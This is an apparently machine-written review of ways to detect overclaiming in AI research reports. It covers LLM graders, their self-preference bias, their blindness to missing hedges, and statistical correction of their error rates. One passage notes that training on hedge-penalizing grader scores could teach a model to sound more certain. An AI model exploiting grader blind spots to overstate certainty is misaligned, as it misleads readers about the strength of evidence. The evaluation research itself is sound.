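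In premature closure, an agent writes as if an open question were settled. GPT-5 gave a 5 to one report's claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a shared model on data that differs between hospitals. The evidence showed that the method helps, but that performance still gets worse as the data become more varied.

The last two patterns also occur in summaries of a single paper, as changes of scope and strength. Unsupported composition depends particularly on combining evidence, and a grader that checks each part of a sentence separately can miss it. The paper gives examples of the three patterns but doesn't count them, so we don't know which is most common.

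### How well the scores match human judgment

To validate the scores, two of the paper's authors independently applied the same rubric to 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. The researchers also tried two other models as graders. The table compares the scores from every other grader, human or model, with Annotator 1's.

| Compared with Annotator 1 | Same score | Within one point | Krippendorff's alpha |
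|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 | 58% | 96% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 93% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 74% | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% | 0.11 |

GPT-5 agreed with Annotator 1 almost as closely as the second annotator did. The appendix text gives slightly lower alphas than its table (0.64 and 0.62 for the first two rows), but this doesn't change the comparison. However, the annotators helped design the method, so outsiders might agree with it less.

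The main results depend on the cut-off at 3, where agreement is weaker. Annotator 1 gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. The other 38% look like false alarms if Annotator 1's scores are the standard. The researchers attribute this to the task's subjectivity, since Cohen's kappa between the two annotators at the same cut-off was 0.62.

That explains only part of it. If both annotators flagged between 30% and 50% of the claims, a kappa of 0.62 would mean each confirmed roughly 73% to 81% of the other's flags. GPT-5's 62% is lower, although with so few claims the gap could be partly due to chance.

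Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 cases in which a model grader had flagged an answer that the benchmark had labeled as free of a planted error. None was a false alarm, and in 22 the grader had found a different real error. The comparison with SmoothScore is imperfect, because those labels covered a narrower question than the one the grader had to answer, while SmoothScore's annotators and GPT-5 applied the same rubric.

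Multiplying the published rates by 0.62 would remove the false alarms but wouldn't account for the smoothed claims that GPT-5 missed. We can't correct for those misses because the paper doesn't report how many of Annotator 1's flags GPT-5 shared.

To check whether the collected evidence was useful, the researchers also had Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revise their reports with it, then scored the results with ResearcherBench's expert-written rubrics. Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 for revision without new material. The evidence apparently contains information that experts want in a report, but these gains don't show that the skeptic agent's objections undermine the original claims.

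### A grader from the same family as the winners

Model graders can favour models from their own family, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same company and model family as Luna and Sol, the two best-scoring systems. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had models from four open families choose between pairs of answers. Each family gave its own answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other families did. The evidence from other kinds of grading is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reported a ratio of 1.27 for GPT-5's preference for its own family, where 1 means no preference, but the interval of 0.95 to 1.68 included 1. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong sign that its graders scored their own families more leniently.

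A grader may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared graders. We can do something similar with the average scores for the 73 claims, which came from three of the seven systems. The last column shows how far Luna's average is below the grader's average for the three systems.

| Grader | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research | Luna relative to the average |
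|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 | −0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 | −0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 | −0.66 |

Bias towards systems from the grader's own model family doesn't seem to explain the ranking. GPT-5 did score Luna better than the annotator did, and the other two systems worse, but the graders from Google and Anthropic favoured Luna by almost as much, and Gemini 2.5 Pro put Google's own system last. All three models spread the systems' scores more widely than the annotator did, and the reasons can't be determined from the data.

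The check covers only about 24 claims per system on average and doesn't include Sol or the two Claude systems. It also applies only to the final score, so it can't detect bias in how GPT-5-mini chose claims and evidence.

The ranking of these three systems looks fairly secure, but the headline percentages could have been much higher with a different grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna, the best of the three, an average of 2.88, close to the 3.04 that GPT-5 gave Gemini Deep Research, the worst.

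### Whether the skeptic agent makes firm claims look smoothed

An agent that searches forty documents for objections will nearly always find some. If every objection lowered the verdict, any firm conclusion would appear to smooth over disagreement.

The design guards against this by telling the skeptic agent that finding no counter-evidence is common and correct. The agent must also separate real counter-evidence from limitations that the claim already admits and from successes of rival methods that the claim doesn't rule out. GPT-5 must judge each quote by its content, whichever agent found it. For example, isolated failures don't refute a claim that something "can work", but one sound counterexample refutes a claim that it "always" works.

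The results suggest that these safeguards work at least partly. Between 37% and 59% of Luna's conclusions scored 1, depending on the dataset. Luna's scores also improved when it received the full documents and instructions to match its conclusions to them. If objections automatically produced bad scores, reports that cite more documents should do worse, since they give the skeptic agent more to search. There is some sign of this across systems, where the correlation is 0.37, but almost none within systems (0.03), except for Sol (0.27).

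None of this shows how often SmoothScore flags a properly stated conclusion. The researchers did not run the pipeline without the skeptic agent or score any human-written reviews. A rate of 93% would be easier to interpret if we knew whether careful experts scored 10% or 60% on the same questions. Human agreement doesn't show it either, because the rubric requires graders to treat the supplied evidence as complete, so the annotators presumably relied on the same objections as GPT-5.

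Studies of AI reviewers show how such a test could work. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and a panel decided which criticisms were clearly false. One system, SKEPTHICAL, raised 106 criticisms of the astrophysics papers, and only 2.8% were clearly false. A critical agent can therefore raise many valid points about a sound paper, so the greater risk for SmoothScore may be accurate objections that matter too little to change the conclusion. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that model reviewers often reject correct hardware code, and it recommends measuring false rejections explicitly. SmoothScore could be tested in a similar way on conclusions that experts had already judged well matched to their evidence.

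### ConflictScore's document-by-document labels

A simpler approach is to ask whether the documents disagree about a claim. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a response into small claims and have a model label every document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow:

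- Count score = conflicted claims ÷ all claims
- Ratio score = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both scores. In the paper's example, a response made the single claim that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supported this and five contradicted it, so the count score was 1 and the ratio score was 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. If five documents had supported the claim and one had contradicted it, the ratio score would have been 0.17, but the count score would still have been 1. If all six had contradicted it, the ratio score would have been 1, but the count score would have been 0 because there would have been no conflict between documents. It is therefore safer to report both scores.

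The labels are quite accurate. In 93% of 2,293 test examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly decided whether the documents conflicted. But many of the examples without a conflict are easy, because they pair one supporting document with random documents on other subjects. On controversial questions with real web pages, there were just 79 cases without a conflict, and three models correctly recognised only 71% to 86% of them.

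A larger problem is that the score may penalize honest reporting. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from conflicting documents on 100 questions, and about half of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims hardly helped. The count score fell from 0.51 to 0.50 for GPT-5.4-mini and rose from 0.54 to 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that models followed the instructions by writing sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y". The extractor splits these into two claims, each of which conflicts with the other document, so a balanced report may score as badly as a one-sided one.

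Conversely, ConflictScore treats a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. This rule is meant to reward sentences that mention both sides, but it also hides claims that are broader than their evidence. If every cited trial tested only older adults, each one partly supports "drug X lowers blood pressure in adults", and none contradicts it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses the opposite rule. Its grader must record support as partial when it covers only one component of a claim, and must preserve the claim's conditions.

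The two methods would probably treat these reports on drug X as follows:

| What the report does | ConflictScore | SmoothScore |
|---|---|---|
| States a benefit that one cited trial contradicts | Finds a conflict | Gives a higher score if the trial matters to the conclusion |
| Extends results from older adults to all adults, with no trial in younger ones | Finds no conflict | Should give a 3, but its second test could allow a 1 |
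| Promises the combined effect of three treatments tested separately | Finds no conflict | Can flag the combination |
| Says that two trials disagree | May find conflicts if it splits the sentence | Gives a 1 |
| Leaves out an unfavourable trial altogether | Finds a conflict only if the trial is among the supplied documents | Misses it, because it reads only cited documents |
| Says only that drug X "might have some effect" | Finds no conflict | Probably gives a 1 |

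ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, so a careless blog post can create a conflict with a large trial. SmoothScore's grader can consider how direct the evidence is and any signs of quality in the quotes, although this makes its verdicts harder to reproduce. The omitted trial is a more serious problem for SmoothScore, because an agent could improve its score by citing only studies that agree with it. Catching this would require a separate search for relevant studies the report didn't cite.

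## Testing whether a model grader notices inflated certainty

SmoothScore, *RIGOURATE* and most other ways of scoring overclaims at scale use a language model as the grader. Researchers usually check such a grader by comparing its scores with people's. If most of the claims in the comparison are easy, the grader's scores could match people's most of the time even if it scores "drug X may lower blood pressure" and "drug X lowers blood pressure" the same. Chen and colleagues tested for this weakness in their August 2026 preprint by making small edits to scientific claims and recording whether each grader's verdict changed.

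### Harmless and meaningful edits

In this invented example, a grader has the results of the drug X trial and must decide whether a sentence overclaims. It correctly accepts the sentence "Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension." It then reads seven edited versions of that sentence.

| Edit | Edited sentence | Should the verdict change? | Grader's verdict |
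|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | In adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension, drug X may lower systolic pressure over 12 weeks. | No | Acceptable |
| More formal wording | Over a 12-week period, drug X may reduce systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | No | Acceptable |
| Formatting | The original sentence as a bullet point | No | Acceptable |
| Wider population | Over 12 weeks, drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults with hypertension. | Yes | Overclaims |
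| Condition removed | Drug X may lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | Yes | Overclaims |
| Hedge removed | Over 12 weeks, drug X lowers systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | Yes | Acceptable |
| Intensifier added | Over 12 weeks, drug X may substantially lower systolic pressure in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension. | Yes | Acceptable |

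Chen and colleagues measure two quantities. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict alone. Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits that change it. If J(x) is the grader's verdict on a claim x, and T(x) is the claim after an edit T, then:

- S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)] when T is harmless
- R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)] when T is meaningful

The grader in the example has S = 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and R = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

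Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the grader is judging. More formal wording, for example, would matter if the grader were rating tone. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is harmless, since changing "some" to "most" can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. If the grader had rejected the faithful sentence and accepted the version without "may", both verdicts would be wrong, but R would go up.

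### Why neither number is enough alone

Three useless graders show the problem:

| Grader | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every sentence | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks each verdict by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier tests of graders mostly measured invariance, by checking whether verdicts stayed the same when an answer's length, formatting or position changed. A grader that accepted everything would pass all of these tests.

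S + R − 1 equals 0 for all three useless graders and 1 for a perfect one, so their claim that no single number can distinguish a valid grader from a broken one is too strong. A better reason to publish both numbers is that they measure different problems. A low S means the verdicts depend partly on irrelevant features of the text, and a low R means the grader treats exaggerated claims much like faithful ones.

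The two numbers also depend on the grader's cut-off. Many graders give a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as an overclaim. Both kinds of edit will change many verdicts if the cut-off is in the middle of the grader's usual range, but few if it is extreme. Differences between two graders at their default settings may therefore mostly reflect their cut-offs. Chen and colleagues asked every grader for a score, applied the cut-offs themselves, and compared the graders at settings where S was at least 0.90.

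### How people decided which edits matter

Chen and colleagues had three people decide which edits were meaningful, because a language model could have shared the graders' blind spots, and the test could then have missed them. The three people read each original and its edited version without knowing which was which, judged whether either one claimed more than the evidence allowed, and had to quote the words that went too far. To avoid shared blind spots, the study also used one family of models to write the edits, another to check that the facts stayed the same, and a third set of families as graders.

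The three annotators each labelled all 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the pairs on average. Agreement was 90% for scope edits and 89% for strength edits, so people recognised inflated certainty about as reliably as widened scope.

A majority of annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to be meaningful. The least successful kind of edit restated a single observation as a general fact, for example by changing "lowered" to "lowers". The annotators confirmed only 26 of these 45 edits, and mostly agreed that the others did not make the claim go too far. This lends some support to the objection that Peters and Chin-Yee's coding treats too many present-tense verbs as errors, although the model may have written these edits poorly.

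Harmless edits were harder to produce. The model was supposed to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is often observed", which look like filler but add to the claim. The annotators judged that 67% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences had changed the claim. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 11% in a new batch of 46.

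Even then, the annotators disagreed about added descriptions such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator thought that 32 of the 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any kind of edit with agreement below 75%, so they excluded both kinds of lengthening. That left 96 harmless edits, all involving word order, formatting or formality. Other researchers had already shown that length sways graders, so S would probably have been lower if the test had included lengthening edits.

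### Results for seven graders

The last column of this table shows how often a grader gave an item the same score when it graded the item again.

| Grader | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits | Same score on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 100% |
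| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the verdict changed after about 32% of meaningful edits and 5.5% of harmless ones. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive grader, kept the same verdict after 44% of the meaningful edits, and Llama 4 Scout kept it after 91%.

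Consistency was a poor guide to sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its score only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0, but it detected the most edits. Since S was still 0.917, most of the changes in its scores must have been too small to cross the cut-off. Llama 4 Scout repeated its scores more often but was the least sensitive of the seven models.

Most of these graders come from their developers' smaller or cheaper product lines. R varied sixfold among them, so the average poorly predicts R for any other model, including GPT-5, which gives SmoothScore's final scores. Chen and colleagues say the test covered four domains but don't name them or report their results separately, so we can't tell whether the result holds in each one.

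### Why graders miss a missing "may"

R was 0.121 higher for scope edits than for strength edits. Chen and colleagues count deleted conditions as strength edits, along with removed hedges and added intensifiers.

Repeatedly resampling the original sentences gave gaps from 0.052 to 0.189. The gap was 0.125 for the 217 edits on which all three annotators agreed, so doubtful labels don't seem to explain it. All seven graders had a gap in the same direction, but Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.003.

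The results for each kind of edit are more useful than the two averages:

| Edit | Kind in the paper | Edits tested | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring domain added | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| One observation made a standing property | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
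| Intensifier added | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
| Word order changed | Harmless | 22 | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 54 | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Harmless | 20 | 2.9% |

Deleted conditions look more like scope edits than strength edits in this table. If we count them as scope edits, the averages become about 38% for scope and 22% for strength, and the gap grows from 0.121 to about 0.16. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the paper's broad definition of strength.

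Graders responded more often to a deleted condition than to an added intensifier, even though the intensifier is visible in the sentence. This fits poorly with the explanation Chen and colleagues gave before the test, when they predicted that graders would miss strength edits because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. Edit size doesn't explain the pattern either, since stronger quantifiers changed sentence length the least and were among the edits that graders detected most. Graders may treat "may" and "substantially" as style and "most patients" as content, but the study didn't test this.

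Chen and colleagues also call 0.121 a lower bound, which seems too confident. They argue that the graders' slight preference for longer sentences should have made scope edits harder to catch, since those edits tended to add words. But the correlation between length and score was at most 0.11, and the gap fell to 0.073 among edits that shortened the sentence. The abstract makes an even bolder claim, that accuracy prompts affect scope and strength in opposite directions, although the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run.

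The gap can distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model removes a hedge from 100 claims and another strengthens a quantifier in 100. A grader that would have accepted all the originals, and that has the average rates in the table, would flag about 21 of the first model's overclaims and 45 of the second's. The second model would appear to overclaim about twice as often, even though both made the same number of errors.

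### Test sets that surface features can solve

Chen and colleagues suggest that other researchers missed this weakness because their test sets could not reveal it. Researchers often validate graders on public collections of answers labeled to show which are better. If the better answers also tend to be longer or differently formatted, a grader can score well without judging the content.

To see how much this matters, they trained simple classifiers on surface features, including length, punctuation, the frequency of hedges, and short strings of letters. The classifiers never saw any evidence for the answers. This is how often they picked the preferred answer from a pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

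| Test set | Correct from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | 67.4% |

The paper gives this range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers and has no result for pairs.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove length cues from a benchmark. Its designers tried to prevent a preference for long answers by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of pairs. Choosing by length came closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents every pair in three styles.

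On a dataset about scientific overclaiming, built by some of the same researchers, the surface classifiers were right 99.6% of the time. Its labels showed which version of each text was intended to be better, and the better versions fell within a narrow range of lengths. Such a dataset is easy to create by accident. Suppose we ask a model for one faithful and one exaggerated summary of the drug X trial, and label each by what we asked for. The faithful sentence has 18 words because it includes the treatment period and the patients' ages. The exaggerated one, "Drug X lowers blood pressure in patients with hypertension", has 9. A grader that always preferred the longer sentence would score perfectly on a dataset of such pairs.

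Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much room a test set leaves for real judgment:

validation power = people's agreement with the labels − the best surface classifier's agreement with the labels

If people agreed with the labels 80% of the time and a surface classifier agreed 67% of the time, the validation power would be 13 percentage points. This example ignores the paper's correction of both figures for chance agreement. The surface classifier should receive the answers in the same form as the grader, singly or in pairs, because results can differ greatly between the two.

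A high surface score doesn't prove that the labels are bad. The labels in MT-Bench are people's votes, and people may like longer answers because those answers contain more useful information. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. None of the public sets marks errors of scope and strength separately, so leakage is a plausible reason why earlier tests missed the gap, but nobody has tested that explanation. Small edits reduce the problem. In Chen and colleagues' own test, the typical scope or strength edit changed a sentence's length by only about 5%.

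### Why hedges swayed graders in an earlier test

An older study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), seems to contradict these results, since it found that hedges strongly affected some graders. It introduced EMBER, a benchmark in which graders must decide whether an answer is correct and ignore how confident it sounds. GPT-4o rewrote answers to include common hedges, such as "I'm not sure", or strengtheners, such as "very confidently", and people checked the rewrites. The first part of the benchmark contains 2,000 factual questions with reference answers. The table shows how many of 844 correct answers by GPT-4 each grader accepted.

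| Grader | Original answer | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five graders accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge. Strengtheners usually reduced acceptance too, but by less. The same bias made some graders seem more accurate on wrong answers. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers in their original form and 87% when they contained a hedge.

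Adding strengtheners or hedges barely changed how accurately people judged the answers. Nine annotators judged 100 questions, with three assigned to each version of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the original answers, 87.3% on those with strengtheners and 87.0% on those with hedges.

In the second part, graders chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction in 823 cases. Adding a hedge to only the correct response reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

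The two studies are compatible because their graders judged different things. EMBER's graders judge whether an answer is correct. "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53" is correct with or without the hedge, so a grader that changes its verdict when the hedge is added has made an error. In the test by Chen and colleagues, graders judge whether a claim fits its evidence, so removing a hedge should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues had planned to include added hedges among their harmless edits, but dropped the idea because a hedge changes the strength of a claim.

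GPT-4o changed its verdict on 19.8% of GPT-4's correct answers when they gained a hedge, and the seven newer graders changed theirs on 21% of claims that lost one. The ideal rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, so nearly the same rate is too high in one test and too low in the other. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the studies used different models and tasks.

The grader's response may also depend on the kind of hedge. "I'm not sure" expresses a speaker's doubt, while the "may" in the drug X sentence describes how strong the evidence is. A grader could easily treat the first as an admission of ignorance and overlook the second.

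Together, the two weaknesses would favour overclaiming, because a summary that kept "may" could lose marks for correctness, while one that dropped it would usually escape a penalty. In one comparison in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Llama 3 70B preferred answers from the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to those answers. If developers trained a model on scores like these, it might learn to sound more certain.

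It is unclear how many current graders have both weaknesses, because the two studies have no graders in common and the ones tested on EMBER are old. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained hedges, and AI systems that review whole papers may even reward added qualifications.

### Flaws that a grader finds but does not score

A grader can also describe an edit accurately and then ignore it. In an early version of their procedure, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim. This removed all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. In each case, the model's notes described the change but treated it as unimportant. The researchers then had people make this decision, because otherwise the test would have contained only strength edits that a model could already recognise.

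The checking model labeled the edited claim as broader in 24.1% of 957 scope edits but only 8.8% of 794 strength edits. Chen and colleagues present this as further support for their main result.

The question's wording makes this support rather weak. The checking model had to label the second sentence's "scope" as broader, narrower or the same. Under the paper's definition, a strength edit doesn't change the scope, so "the same" was arguably the right answer. The model also had to choose the kind of change from a list that did not include added intensifiers.

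The appendix prints the checking model's prompt but not the one given to the seven graders. If the graders' prompt also asked about scope, its wording may have caused part of the 0.121 gap in the main test.

A grading prompt should therefore ask about certainty in a separate question, such as "Does the summary state the finding more firmly than the source does?" It also helps to compare a grader's comments with its scores. If the grader mentions a missing "may" but scores the claim as faithful, it noticed the change but didn't penalize it, either because of the scoring rule or because it judged the change unimportant. Clearer score levels might fix this, but they are unlikely to help a grader that never noticed the change.

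### Judging the evidence without a hedge to compare

A grader can look for a missing "may" only if the source contains one, and some future sources may not. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing research papers with structured sets of files for AI agents to read. Each claim links to the experiments and raw results behind it, but the text leaves out hedges to save space. The entry for the drug X trial might read "drug X lowers systolic pressure" and link to the trial data. A grader that compared a summary with this entry would find no missing hedge. To spot the overclaim, it would have to check the interval from 1 to 11 mmHg and judge the evidence too weak for "lowers".

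*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) investigated whether models already contain information about the strength of evidence. The study used 20,611 short clinical claims, graded as having high, moderate, low or very low evidence, and 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It used a simple classifier to predict each claim's grade from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It also asked the models to state the grade in words.

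The classifier's median AUROC was 71.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. Its predictions correlated with the true grades at 0.34, while the models' stated grades correlated with them at about −0.03. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence but don't express it.

The signal may have little to do with judging evidence. A classifier that saw only the words and letter patterns in the claims did better, with an AUROC of 78.9. When the activation-based classifier was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its AUROC fell to 52.0, probably because it had learned which vocabulary goes with which source.

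The study also reports median accuracy, which was 47% for the activation-based classifier and 22% for the stated grades. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time.

The task was also nearly impossible to do by reasoning. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score ranked within that database. The models saw only the claim, not the trial, so they had to guess the rank. A model that guessed wrong might still judge evidence correctly if it was shown the evidence. The study therefore only weakly supports the argument Chen and colleagues cite it for, that models represent how firmly a claim is stated but fail to act on it when grading.

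### Responding too strongly to each piece of evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more direct test, in which the models were given evidence. Each question contained a hypothesis, such as "drug D reduces the activity of gene G in cell line C", and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model then stated the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis. The questions covered drug effects in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic links to human traits.

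GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 73.7 and 75.2 on the same scale. Their probabilities were much less useful, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

The models' probabilities were too low on average, partly because most randomly chosen drugs don't affect most genes, but the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities modestly but made their rankings worse.

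Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured how much a model changes its estimate after each new result, which doesn't depend on the starting probability. Their measure, β, is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and less than 1 if they are too large. Suppose a model goes from 20% to 50% after reading one trial, which multiplies the odds by 4. If β is 0.5, the evidence justifies multiplying the odds by only about 4^0.5 = 2, which gives 33%. If β is 0.13, it justifies a rise to only 23%. Every model had a β below 1. The lowest value, 0.13, came from a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when it answered without reasoning first. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were between 0.13 and 0.89, the value for the best specially trained version of Qwen3.

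In the questions about drug effects, some models also relied too heavily on genome-wide summaries, which are only indirectly related to the hypothesis, and gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way.

A grader with these habits might accept "drug X lowers blood pressure" after one positive trial because it treats that trial as stronger evidence than it is. This is only an inference, since the study asked for forecasts from structured experimental results, not judgments of wording. A model's forecasts could also be good overall without changing by the right amount. The trained version of Qwen3 with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a β of only 0.41.

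Because the models did better at ranking, we could show a grader the trial results with both "may lower" and "lowers" and ask which fits better, instead of asking whether "lowers" is acceptable. The grader would not need an absolute standard. This may not work, though, since the much older models in Wright and Augenstein's study did better when they rated two texts separately. The edited claims from Chen and colleagues would be a good test, because people have already decided which version goes too far.

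## Estimating the true rate from imperfect grades

A grader that misses some overclaims and flags some sound claims will report the wrong overclaiming rate. If we know how often it makes each mistake, we can estimate the true rate from the share of claims it flags. To measure these error rates, people have to label a sample of claims, and most of the difficulty is in drawing that sample.

### From flags to a rate

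The hit rate is the share of true overclaims that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other claims that it flags. The flagged rate combines the two:

flagged rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

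Suppose two systems both overclaim in 50% of their claims, and the grader's false-alarm rate is 10% for both. System A overclaims by widening scope, which the grader catches 70% of the time, while System B does so by inflating strength, which the grader catches 40% of the time. These hit rates may be too high, since the seven graders tested on small edits changed their verdicts on only about a third of the meaningful edits.

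| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaims flagged, as a share of all claims | 0.70 × 50% = 35% | 0.40 × 50% = 20% |
| False alarms, as a share of all claims | 0.10 × 50% = 5% | 0.10 × 50% = 5% |
| Flagged rate | 40% | 25% |
| Corrected with the system's own hit rate | (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 50% | (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 50% |
| Corrected with a pooled hit rate of 55% | 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 67% | 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 33% |

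The two systems overclaim equally often, but System B is flagged less often. The last row corrects both systems' rates with a single hit rate, measured on an equal mix of their overclaims. System A then appears to overclaim twice as often as System B, and the false gap grows from 15 points to 33, so for this comparison the pooled correction is worse than no correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case with real data. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true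 difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

The formula divides by the hit rate (the share of right answers graded as right) minus the false-alarm rate, so a small difference between the two magnifies every other error. The difference was only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each system, with an interval, before using the same error rates for different systems. Similar differences don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On math questions, the two models' differences were statistically compatible, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were almost equally accurate.

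### When the formula gives no useful answer

The correction requires a hit rate above the false-alarm rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). When overclaims are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If a grader with a 70% hit rate flags 12% of claims, the estimated true rate is 3% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 11% if it is 5%.

The formula cannot estimate the true rate when a grader flags nothing, because it then gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. This gate was an extreme case because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and did not use the model grader's quality scores.

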